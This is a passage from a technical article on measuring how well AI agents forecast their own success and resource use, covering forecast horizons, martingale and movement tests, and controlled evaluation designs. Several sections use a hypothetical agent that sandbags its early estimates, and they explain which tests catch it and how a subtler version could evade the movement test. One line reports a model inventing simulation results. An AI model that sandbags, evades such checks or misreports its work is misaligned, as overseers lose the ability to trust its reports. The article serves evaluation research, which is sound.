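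In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models' ranges were too low more often than too high at every stage of the run. No model's ranges contained the true amount much more than half the time. In the warehouse setting, the middle of the range was usually closer to the true storage space than linear extrapolation was, especially early in the run. For money spent, extrapolation was often just as accurate.

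To judge whether later answers were better, Lin and colleagues treated any range as a forecast that the run would succeed. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which scores each of the two possible answers on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two scores. On Sokoban, Gemini scored 40% using only its first answers and 62% using all of them. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B scored 48% using only its first answers and 35% using all of them.

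These changes don't measure how much the models learned, because failed runs often last longer and so contribute more answers to the "all turns" score. The warehouse doesn't have this problem, because every run there has the same length and half the targets are unreachable. On the first turn, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 33.3%, which is what they would have scored by giving the same answer every time. Over all turns, they scored 63% and 65%.

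Some of that gain may still be tracking. The model had access to its spending and its limits, and some targets were out of reach because a limit was too tight. A rule that output "impossible" once spending passed a limit would also improve over the run without any foresight. To separate tracking from foresight, evaluators would have to leave out the turns after spending passed a limit.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still forecast success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used, and the rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues conclude that models recognise failure too late, but they labelled every turn of a failed run "impossible", including turns when the agent could still have succeeded. This labelling would count a model as wrong even if it correctly estimated an 80% chance of success early in such a run.

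Despite this delay, stopping at the first "impossible" saved the 28% to 64% of tokens mentioned earlier. A single such answer stops a run, so even an unreliable signal has many chances to work. If a failing run had an independent 25% chance of being flagged on each turn, 76% of failing runs would stop within five turns (1 − 0.75⁵). Stopping early saved almost no tokens on the search questions, where most models needed only two to four turns.

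False alarms accumulate over successive checks. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, point out that two checks that each let through 98% of successful runs will together let through only 96% if they stop different runs. They set the thresholds for six successive checks together, so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90%, passes all of them.

### Progress measured in hindsight

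A user can't apply a finding about forecasts made at the halfway point, because nobody knows during a run when it is half over. Fifteen steps could be most of a short run or the beginning of a long one. Percentage checkpoints also reveal how long a run will last. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* instead uses checkpoints that can be computed during the run, such as a fixed number of turns.

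Fixed steps have a different problem because short runs drop out. In Ruan and colleagues' data, over a third of runs ended within two rounds, so later checks covered only the rest. Suppose an agent's estimates separate easy tasks from hard ones but carry no other information. If the easy tasks finish by step 5, the AUROC will fall to 0.5 at step 6, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Evaluators can compute the whole curve on one fixed group of runs, all long enough to have an estimate at every distance shown, so that every point covers the same runs. The result describes only long runs, so they should also report how many runs they excluded. Li and colleagues' minimum of 11 steps probably excluded many runs on Humanity's Last Exam, where the average was 13.5 steps.

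Pooling the estimates from all runs gives long runs too much influence. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains its predictors with each partial run weighted by 1/(T + 1), where T is the length of the full run, so that every run counts equally. Computing skill separately at each distance has a similar effect because each run contributes at most one estimate to each calculation.

### How much was knowable

A short horizon may reflect a poor forecaster or an unpredictable task. If the outcome is a coin flip until step 8, the tracker's constant 0.5 is the best possible forecast, so training can't improve it. Meteorologists face the same uncertainty. In 1969, Edward Lorenz estimated the limit of weather prediction at about 17 days, but Buizza and Leutbecher found that forecasts still had skill at 22 days. They describe their figure as how far ahead an imperfect model can predict, not as a theoretical limit.

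Evaluators can put bounds on what an agent could have known. Any predictor that reads the same transcript gives a lower bound, since whatever it predicts correctly must have been predictable. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read partial BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. The table compares GLM-5.1's AUROC with that of GLM-4.7's own confidence.

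| Progress | GLM-4.7's confidence | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The monitor did better than the agent until the end, so the transcripts contained early warning signs that the agent's confidence didn't reflect. Some of the monitor's advantage may come from run length, because longer runs have time for more failed searches by their halfway point.

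An agent's internal state may show signs of failure before the transcript does. Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small models and could predict failure from the first round. Visible features, such as error messages and output length, predicted failure barely better than chance in the first round and became useful around the third or fourth. But these results pool different tasks, so the classifiers may have been recognising hard tasks rather than failing attempts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found that early predictions from internal activity were weak among attempts at the same task.

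A predictor can do better with examples of how a task usually succeeds or fails. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) gave a predictor labelled runs of the same task and had it compare each new run with them. On complete runs, it separated successes from failures within a task with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. A version that read unfinished runs was accurate enough to stop some training runs early, which cut training computation by up to 47% with little effect on the trained agent's success rate. An agent on a new task has no such examples, so its horizon may reasonably be shorter.

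Restarting the agent gives an upper bound on how informative an estimate can be. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the exact state of the computer at chosen steps of a run, gave the agent its history up to each step, and let it continue from there many times with the remaining budget. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V, the agent's true chance of success from that step. For a group of runs, the best possible Brier score at a given distance is the average of V(1 − V).

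If evaluators run K continuations from each step and observe that a share v succeed, they can estimate V(1 − V) as v(1 − v) × K/(K − 1). For example, if six of eight continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.75 × 0.25 × 8/7 = 0.21. Evaluators can average these figures, calculate the corresponding skill at each distance, and compare it with the agent's. If restarts show skill 12 steps ahead and the agent shows it only three steps ahead, the agent could in principle give nine more steps of warning. If both show skill only three steps ahead, the limit comes from the task.

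To use this comparison, evaluators must restart successful runs as well as failed ones. Shen and colleagues restarted only failed runs because they wanted to know where those runs had gone wrong. In each, they identified a *point of no return*, the step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. The point of no return would also be a fairer label for Lin and colleagues' test, since forecasting success is clearly a mistake only after that point.

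V may overstate what the agent could have known, because it depends on facts that the agent can't see. In the qutebrowser task described earlier, the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in another project. If the agent always guessed the wrong name, every restart would fail and V would be zero from the first step. An estimate of 45% could still be reasonable if the agent had no way to check the name.

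Restarts also take a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, and could faithfully rebuild only 74% of the runs they tried. They ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, the range they chose to study.

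Asking a model to read the transcript and mark where the run went wrong would take much less compute, but it measures something different. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in each failed run, then restarted the agent just before and just after the marked steps. At 64 of the 95 steps they tested, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen.

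## Testing whether revisions are predictable

Evaluators need to know how the runs ended to measure skill and forecast horizons, but they need only the estimates to start testing whether revisions are predictable. If an agent makes full use of what it knows, its next revision should be zero on average, so systematic drift in its revisions suggests that it isn't using everything it knows.

### Why a predictable revision should already have happened

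Suppose an agent is about to run a test that it thinks is as likely to pass as to fail. It would raise its estimated chance of success to 0.9 after a pass and lower it to 0.3 after a failure. The expected value of its next estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so it should state 0.6 now. If it states 0.8, it should expect its estimate to fall by 0.2 on average. Since it can already predict this fall, it should lower its estimate before running the test.

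The general proof takes one line. Let p_t = P(Y = 1 | h_t), the target that Hathidara sets for an agent's confidence at each step. Because Y is either 1 or 0, p_t is also the expected value of Y. The history at the next step, h_(t+1), contains everything in h_t. The law of total expectation, which averages over all the ways the next step could go, then gives

E[p_(t+1) | h_t] = E[E[Y | h_(t+1)] | h_t] = E[Y | h_t] = p_t

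The expected revision, p_(t+1) − p_t, is therefore zero. This is the *martingale property*. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value.

The expected revision can be zero even if rises and falls aren't equally common. If an agent is rightly 90% sure of success just before the result appears, its estimate will rise by 0.1 nine times out of ten and fall by 0.9 the other time, so the average revision is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Small, steady rises in most runs can therefore be rational if a few runs contain large falls. The size of a revision can also be predictable, since an agent may know that the next test will be very informative.

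For resource use, the property applies to the forecast of the total. An agent that has used 200,000 tokens and expects to use 300,000 more should expect its forecast of the total to stay at 500,000 on average, while its forecast of the remainder falls as it uses tokens.

Real estimates are never exact conditional probabilities, as *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) notes about estimates of a patient's risk. In practice, a test needs to measure how far an agent's estimates depart from the property, and in which direction.

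### Regressing the revision on the estimate

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the property with a regression. Across many runs, they fit a straight line that predicts the revision from the current estimate c_t:

c_(t+1) − c_t = α + β × c_t + error

If the expected revision is zero at every value of c_t, then α and β are both zero. The Martingale Score is the slope, β.

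A positive slope means high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call *entrenchment*. A negative slope means estimates tend to move back from the extremes, which suggests *over-reaction*, where the agent moved too far on earlier evidence. With α = 0.1 and β = −0.2, for example, an estimate of 0.9 falls by 0.08 on average at the next step, and an estimate of 0.1 rises by 0.08.

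The slope alone can mislead. The sandbagger in the earlier three-agent example gives 0.2 on all 100 tasks at step 1, so an evaluator can't compute a slope for that step. The average revision does reveal the sandbagging. At step 2, the estimates rise by 0.6 on half the tasks and stay the same on the rest, an average of +0.3. If an evaluator pools every revision up to the reveal point at step 8, estimates of 0.2 rise by 0.075 on average while estimates of 0.8 don't change on average, which gives a slope of −0.125. That looks like over-reaction, although the sandbagger received no evidence between steps 1 and 2. Evaluators should therefore report the average revision at each step along with the slope.

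A related regression compares each revision with the error that remains after it. If estimates that have just risen turn out too high, the agent over-reacted. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports this regression for Qwen3-32B's forecasts of the next value in a series of numbers. Like the people in an earlier experiment, the model over-reacted most when shocks to the series faded quickly and least when they were permanent. Evaluators could use the same regression to check whether an agent becomes too confident after a test passes, but they would need to know the outcomes.

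### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a different test from the martingale property. They measure *movement* as the squared revision, (p_(t+1) − p_t)², and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For one step, expanding the squares gives

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p_t − 1)(p_t − p_(t+1))

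At step t, the agent already knows 2p_t − 1, and the expected value of p_t − p_(t+1) is zero. The product of the two is therefore zero on average, and so is its sum over any number of steps. So a rational agent's expected movement equals its expected reduction in uncertainty. If the agent always ends up certain, its total movement should average p(1 − p), where p is its first estimate.

For example, the estimated probability that two fair coin tosses both land heads starts at 0.25. Half the time the first toss is tails and the estimate drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

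Applied to the agents from the earlier examples, the test gives these averages per run:

| Agent | Average revision after step 1 | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Learner | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sandbagger | +0.3 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The tracker and the forecaster each move once, to 0 or 1 when the result appears, so their average movement equals their Brier score just before the result. The sandbagger makes the same moves as the forecaster, but on half the tasks it first jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. This adds 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to its average movement but doesn't reduce its uncertainty, since 0.2 and 0.8 are equally uncertain. Its average movement is therefore about 2.1 times what it should be.

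A subtler sandbagger could pass this test. The factor 2p_t − 1 is zero at 0.5, so the test can't detect anything wrong with a revision that starts there. If the sandbagger gave 0.5 at step 1 on the tasks it privately rates at 0.8, then gave 0.8 at step 2, its movement would be 0.09 and its uncertainty would fall by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. The test would miss this drift, but the average revision would still reveal it.

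Excess movement has several possible causes. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, an updater that gave each new signal 25% too much weight moved 1.27 times as much as it should have. Another moved 2.44 times as much as it should have because it kept only three quarters of its earlier log-odds at each step (log-odds are a scale on which independent evidence adds up). An agent on a long task could plausibly make either error, by giving too much weight to its latest test result or by forgetting earlier ones.

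Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to real forecasts. About 3,400 volunteers forecast geopolitical events, and their estimates moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. A website algorithm's estimates of the chance of winning a baseball game moved 7% too little, and prices on a sports betting market moved about 5% too much.

For forecasts of amounts, such as tokens, movement should equal the reduction in variance on average, so evaluators also need to know how uncertain the agent was. Otherwise, they can't reject any series of forecasts as too volatile to be rational, because a small chance of enormous token use could justify almost any swing.

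### A tracker passes

The tracker passes the test, and so would any agent that based calibrated estimates only on the visible results. If c_t = P(Y = 1 | v_t), the one-line proof still works with v_t in place of h_t. The martingale property requires an agent to use the information behind its estimates consistently, but not to read the code, notice a suspicious function or look for any evidence. Augenblick and Rabin similarly note that a person who ignores a signal has beliefs that are coherent for someone who never received it.

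Coherence is therefore not evidence of foresight. An agent that estimates the average success rate at the start of every run and keeps that estimate until it sees the result will pass the test, while a well-informed agent whose estimates waver will fail. From step 2 on, even the sandbagger, which fails, gives more useful estimates than the tracker.

Calibration doesn't imply coherence either. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster that uses only the latest signal. Suppose success and failure are equally likely beforehand and each signal is right 75% of the time. The forecaster says 0.75 after a good signal and 0.25 after a bad one, and it is calibrated at every step. But successive signals disagree 37.5% of the time, and each disagreement adds 0.5² = 0.25 to movement. Over ten revisions, movement adds up to 0.94 on average, while uncertainty doesn't fall.

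Coherence tests are most useful as a supplement to skill scores. Users can get better estimates from a skilled agent by correcting its drift, but making an unskilled agent's revisions coherent won't give it skill.

### Tests on language models

Early tests on language models used simpler tasks than agents perform. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 could continue a series of random outcomes, like flips of a biased coin. If a model's predictions are a martingale, its average prediction shouldn't change as it generates more of the series, because the outcomes it generates contain no new evidence. With 50 observed flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more common when they generated 100.

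Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a milder problem on ordinary multiple-choice questions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly, the average probabilities of its answers drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Agents that can see their own earlier estimates might show a similar drift just from being asked again.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question:

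- whether real events would happen, using questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds
- whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

Each model reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o read the steps and assigned each one a belief between 0 and 1. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. It averaged 0.037 for event forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.1 means that, at each reasoning step, a belief of 0.9 rises by 0.08 more on average than a belief of 0.1. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

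On the forecasting questions, set-ups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. This fits the idea that entrenchment harms accuracy, but a comparison between set-ups can't rule out a common cause.

Some of the apparent entrenchment could come from the judge, which saw the whole chain of reasoning before rating the beliefs. If the later steps influenced its ratings of the earlier ones, an early belief would be rated as already leaning towards the revision that followed, and even a rational reasoner would show a positive slope. The judge's ratings correlated well with those of other models and two people, but these raters followed the same procedure and could have shared the bias.

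*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to an agent's work, because new evidence arrived between estimates. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best recipe in tables of real experimental results. A recipe might combine a base, a solvent and a temperature. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed three to ten experiments and then received their results.

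Akke and colleagues measured the model's beliefs in two ways. For *stated beliefs*, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and assigned each option a probability of belonging to the best recipe. For *action beliefs*, the researchers used how often each option appeared in the proposed experiments. The two measures correlated at 0.76 across 13,484 reasoning traces from six datasets. A seventh dataset was too hard to analyse this way.

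Every model over-reacted. At every step, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty and the slope was negative. The pattern was the same whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels, or disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and trees. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones, but that alone isn't evidence of over-reaction, since the first results may be the most informative.

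The stated beliefs were also overconfident, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from the judge. A judge that exaggerates every belief would also exaggerate how much the beliefs change. Action beliefs avoid this problem and gave the same result, but by that measure an experimenter that deliberately tries new options in each round will appear to change its mind even if it hasn't.

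The models that He and colleagues tested seemed to hold their opinions too firmly, while those that Akke and colleagues tested changed theirs too readily. These results are compatible. In the first study, the models mostly reasoned without new evidence, so they could only elaborate on what they already thought. In the second, they received a few noisy results and read too much into them. An agent debugging a program both reasons without new evidence and receives test results, so it might become entrenched while reasoning and overreact to the results. Neither study tested models' beliefs about their own chance of success.

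Some of the coding-agent experiments described earlier show drift in such estimates. For example, if the outcome counts as the final estimate, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by an average of 37 points from before the run to the end.

### Noisy readings look like over-reaction

Any reading of an agent's belief contains some random error, whether a judge extracts the belief or the agent states it. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower. The belief then appears to move away from an extreme even if it never changed.

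Take the forecaster again, and suppose each reading before the reveal point is off by 0.1, upwards or downwards at random. Its true beliefs, 0.8 and 0.2, have a variance of 0.09, and the errors have a variance σ² = 0.01. A rational agent's slope should be zero, but the regression now gives

−σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²) = −0.01 / 0.10 = −0.1

Noise also increases movement, because each revision between two noisy readings contains two independent errors, which together add 2σ² = 0.02. Over the six revisions from step 1 to step 7, these errors produce a movement of 0.12, although the forecaster's belief stays the same. The final revision, to an exact 0 or 1, adds 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. Total movement is therefore 0.29, while the measured reduction in uncertainty is only 0.15. An honest, rational forecaster has 1.9 times the movement it should, nearly as much as the sandbagger.

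Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the reading before the current one:

corrected slope = Cov(c_(t+1) − c_t, c_(t−1)) / Cov(c_t, c_(t−1))

The error in c_(t−1) doesn't appear in either later reading, so it no longer creates a false link. For the noisy forecaster, the numerator is 0 and the denominator is 0.09, which gives the correct slope of 0.

Comparing neighbouring revisions gives the correction for movement. An error of +0.1 in one reading makes the revision before it 0.1 too high and the revision after it 0.1 too low. The product of the two revisions therefore averages −σ², or −0.01 here. Multiplying by −2 gives 0.02, the excess to subtract from movement for each revision.

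Akke and colleagues tried both corrections on a simulated rational agent, with about as much noise as in the judge's readings. The corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 per step to −0.001. The language models still over-reacted after these corrections, so noise of this kind doesn't explain the result. They credit Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the bias in the earlier methods during a search for bugs, although its proposed fix was incomplete.

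The corrections assume that errors at different steps are independent, which is false if a judge misreads the same phrase in every round. The movement correction can also remove real over-reaction if the agent reverses it at the next step, because the reversal looks like noise. The corrected slope requires an earlier reading, so it can't be computed for an agent's first revision, which is where the sandbagger's drift appears.

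Random variation in the agent's answers is harder to classify. If an agent might say 0.7 or 0.9 by chance, a researcher studying its beliefs may want to remove the variation, but a user who acts on a single answer is affected by it. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that large random changes in a person's real beliefs should count as irrational.

For these tests, it is better to leave out missing answers and compare the estimates on either side of the gap. If an evaluator records a missing answer as 0.5, as Hathidara does, an agent that stays at 0.9 but skips one answer appears to move to 0.5 and back, which adds 0.32 to its movement.

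### How many runs, and which steps to compare

Small faults take many runs to detect. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sequences of beliefs and counted how often each test found a fault, with a false alarm rate of about 5%:

| Fault | Test | 10 sequences | 30 sequences | 100 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives new signals 20% too much weight | Movement | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Starts at 0.6 when 0.5 is correct | Movement | 5% | 5% | 6% |
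| Starts at 0.6 when 0.5 is correct | Average revision | 11% | 20% | 52% |

The movement test can hardly detect a wrong starting point, which is the fault most relevant to sandbagging. Checking the average revision works better, but with 100 sequences it still detects a 10-point error only about half the time.

The sandbagger in the example is much easier to catch. Its first revision averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so over 100 independent runs the standard error is 0.03, a tenth of the average revision. But suppose an agent with the forecaster's knowledge understates every first estimate by only 5 percentage points, and the evaluator compares these estimates with the outcomes. The forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the evaluator needs about 500 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

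The number of revisions is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Suppose an agent's chance of success rises slightly at every step unless a rare disaster occurs. A sample with no disasters will have hundreds of small rises and no falls, and a standard test will wrongly detect a drift. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin use their test only if total movement across all sequences is at least 3. Reaching that threshold takes about 12 of the tracker's runs or 19 of the forecaster's.

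The same surprise can also affect several runs of a task, so evaluators should resample whole tasks, as they do when measuring a forecast horizon. The 673,702 individual beliefs in the biochemical study aren't fully independent either, because they come from only six datasets and the probabilities within each set of options must add up to 1.

Opposite faults can cancel out when evaluators pool all the steps. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's datasets, movement and uncertainty reduction nearly balanced overall, but only because early over-reaction offset later under-reaction. Separate results for early and late steps would reveal both faults.

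Measuring estimates at a fixed fraction of a run's length can create a false drift. Suppose a rational agent starts every run with an estimate of 0.5 and learns at step 2 whether it has succeeded. If it has, it stops immediately. If not, it keeps trying in vain until step 4. The halfway point is step 1 in successful runs, when its estimate is still 0.5, and step 2 in failed runs, when its estimate is 0. Its average estimate at the halfway point is therefore 0.25, although it made no mistake. The martingale property applies to fixed steps and to events that the agent can recognise as they happen, such as submitting a patch. Using fractional checkpoints may therefore account for part of the fall in Claude Opus 4.5's estimates during its runs.

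When some runs end early, evaluators should carry their outcomes forward, so that the averages at later steps still cover every run.

### Coherent under a wrong model

An agent can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still fail these tests, because its probabilities may differ from the ones that generate the data. Following the rules guarantees the martingale property only under the agent's own probabilities. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) makes this distinction formally.

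Suppose an agent believes that its patches pass the decisive test 90% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. It estimates 0.9 before each test and moves to 1 or 0 afterwards. The expected revision is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 under the agent's belief, but 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.4 under the true rate. The agent's estimates therefore show a large downward drift on average, even though it responds correctly to every result.

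The objection makes little difference to someone who relies on the estimates, because a predictable error of 40 points is worth correcting whatever its source. It matters more to evaluators who want to explain the error. An upward drift after step 1 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish intent, because it could come from a sandbagger or from an honest agent that underestimates itself.

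An agent with a wrong model can also pass the test. For example, an agent that stays at 0.9 throughout every run shows no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin recommend adding the true outcome to the end of each sequence of estimates. If only half the runs succeed, the last revision then averages −0.4 and the agent fails.

Even with outcomes included, the test will pass an agent whose model is wrong but happens to have the right average. Suppose half the tasks are easy and always succeed, the other half are hard and always fail, and the agent can't tell them apart. It passes by estimating 0.5 every time. To find out what an agent should have concluded from the evidence, evaluators need a task for which they can compute the correct estimate.

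## Testing revisions with the same start and the same evidence

In an ordinary run, evaluators rarely know what an agent should have concluded from the evidence. The regression and movement tests can detect drift, but they can't show what the estimate should have been. The gain in accuracy over a run can't show this either, because it depends on how good the first estimate was, what evidence turned up, and how well the agent used it.

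Suppose two agents write the same patch and run the same visible test. Correct patches pass this test 90% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time, so a pass triples the odds that the patch is correct. After a pass, one agent raises its estimate that the patch is correct from 0.5 to 0.75 and the other from 0.2 to 0.43, and both revisions are exactly right. If the patch is correct, their Brier scores improve by 0.19 and 0.31 respectively, so the agent with the worse start seems to have learned more. If the patch is faulty, both scores get worse.

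Averaging over many runs evens out luck, but not differences in starting points or in the choice of evidence. An agent that runs more informative tests will gain more accuracy even if it interprets the results no better. Controlled designs deal with these problems by holding part of the process fixed.

| Design | What the evaluator fixes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start | The opening estimates | How much each agent improves them |
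| Computed posterior | The prior and the evidence | How well the agent combines the two |
| Planted event | A change in the agent's situation | How the estimate responds to that change |

### A shared start

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, replay the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents forecast 330 events, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister, and can search only articles published up to the simulated date. For each question, they can divide their probability among up to five answers of their own. A forecast scores

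1 − Σ (p − y)²

where p is the probability given to an answer, y is 1 for the true answer and 0 for any other, and the sum includes the true answer even if the agent didn't name it. Certainty scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and making no prediction scores 0. Goel and colleagues call this a Brier skill score, but its zero point is making no prediction, not predicting the average success rate.

In the standard version, each agent makes its own opening forecasts. GPT-5.5 did best, with about 25% of its top answers correct, but its first-day forecasts were also the best, so its lead doesn't show that it revised well. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with every agent starting from the forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest agent.

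From this shared start, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts. GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus barely improved. None of them reached 0, the score for making no prediction, although they were shown their negative scores as questions resolved.

The agents could have done better without new evidence. Suppose an agent inherits a forecast of 0.8 for an answer to which it would assign 0.2. By the agent's own beliefs, keeping the forecast at 0.8 gives an expected score of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.8² = −0.32, while lowering it to 0.2 gives 0.04. An agent that replaced every inherited forecast with its own beliefs would therefore have an expected score of at least 0, provided those beliefs were calibrated.

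Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents were anchored to the bad forecasts. But in the prompt, they told the agents not to re-predict a question from scratch without specific new evidence, and to skip questions that had none. They also described the forecasts on file as the agent's own. An agent that followed these instructions would keep forecasts it would not have made itself. Repeating the experiment without the instructions would show how much of the anchoring came from the prompt.

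Agents that start from the same forecasts may still differ in what they already know. GPT-5.5 could correct some of Qwen's forecasts on the first day using prior knowledge, and this would look like learning from the news. A control run with no new articles would measure this effect. Goel and colleagues ran such a control for GPT-5.5, but started it from the model's own forecasts. GPT-5.5's final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when new articles arrived each day. Without new evidence, its revisions only made it more confident, and its final score was negative.

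GPT-5.5 did better when it had no earlier forecast to revise. When asked about each question separately, one day before the question resolved, it got 31.2% right. This is consistent with anchoring, but the agent may also have done better because it could concentrate on one question instead of managing 330. Only its top answers improved, and its score for the full set of probabilities was about the same.

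Agents also choose which forecasts to revise. In the shared-start experiment, there were only 46 questions on which every agent revised its forecast at least once. Scores rose much faster on these than on the full set, probably because strong evidence had arrived. Judging agents only on the forecasts they revise would therefore make them look more adaptable than they are.

To limit tracking, Goel and colleagues moved each question's resolution date to the earliest date when public evidence settled the answer. One discarded question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at an April 2026 meeting on measles. A model with web search judged that the answer, Mexico, was already clear in November 2025. The same method could mark reveal points in agents' runs, although a model may miss the earliest evidence.

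Akke and colleagues found the opposite of anchoring in their biochemical experiments, where the first batch of results seemed to overwrite most of the models' prior beliefs. The findings may differ because those models received the results directly, while the FutureSim agents had to decide which forecasts to question and then search for evidence.

### A computed posterior

In a classic psychology experiment from the 1960s, people watched poker chips being drawn from one of two bags and estimated which bag it was. The bags held known mixtures of colours, so Bayes' rule gave the correct probability after every draw. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted this idea for seven open language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model sees coin flips one at a time and predicts the next. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct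 probability of heads after h heads in t flips is

(1 + h) / (2 + t)

After three heads in four flips, the correct estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. A model that answers 0.9 has moved in the right direction but too far, and an evaluator can tell without seeing another flip. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

The models also revised differently when they took part in a conversation. In a task about judging personal disputes, they favoured the user more when talking to the user than when reading the same evidence as observers. Replaying a recorded run to a model could therefore hide a bias that affects its estimates during live work.

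Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, extended this approach to agents that choose their own evidence. In their ProteinWorld environment, the agent has to identify one of eight invented proteins by choosing among six experiments. The prompt gives a prior and the exact distributions that determine the results for each protein. Filbry and colleagues compare three sets of beliefs over 40 runs:

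- The *model* chooses experiments and states a probability for each protein.
- The *passive reference agent* sees the results of the model's experiments and applies Bayes' rule to them.
- The *active reference agent* applies Bayes' rule and also chooses its own experiments.

The passive reference has the same prior and evidence as the model, so any difference between their estimates comes from how the model combined the prior with the evidence. The comparison with the active reference also includes the effect of choosing less useful experiments.

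Filbry and colleagues work through a smaller example with four proteins, each with a prior of 0.25. One measurement gives −1.47. The probability density of this result is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for one called Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. The equal priors cancel, so the correct probability of Xylocorein is

0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967

Without reasoning, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked them correctly but gave the evidence far too little weight. Checking this one answer against the outcome could be misleading, because if the protein turned out to be Nebulase, the model's answer would get a better Brier score than the correct probabilities.

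To measure the error, Filbry and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p_ref × ln(p_ref / p_model)

Here p_ref is the passive reference's probability for a protein and p_model is the model's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and in this example it is 0.32.

The measure gives an especially large penalty to a model that rules out something still possible. In a harder example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave zero probability to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. Filbry and colleagues replace zeros with one in a million to keep the result finite, but this protein alone still adds about 3.3 to the divergence. The large penalty is reasonable for sequential work, because an agent that really assigned zero probability to a hypothesis could never raise it by Bayes' rule.

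Whether the models could reason before answering made a large difference:

- **No reasoning.** All five models tested diverged substantially from the passive reference. By the end, the active reference gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points more probability than the models did.
- **Reasoning.** The three models tested with reasoning had divergences close to zero in the simple version of ProteinWorld. Gemma 4 31B matched the active reference.
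- **Reasoning and code.** In a harder version that has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run simulations. Without a way to run code, it sometimes reported invented simulation results. With Python, it matched the active reference.

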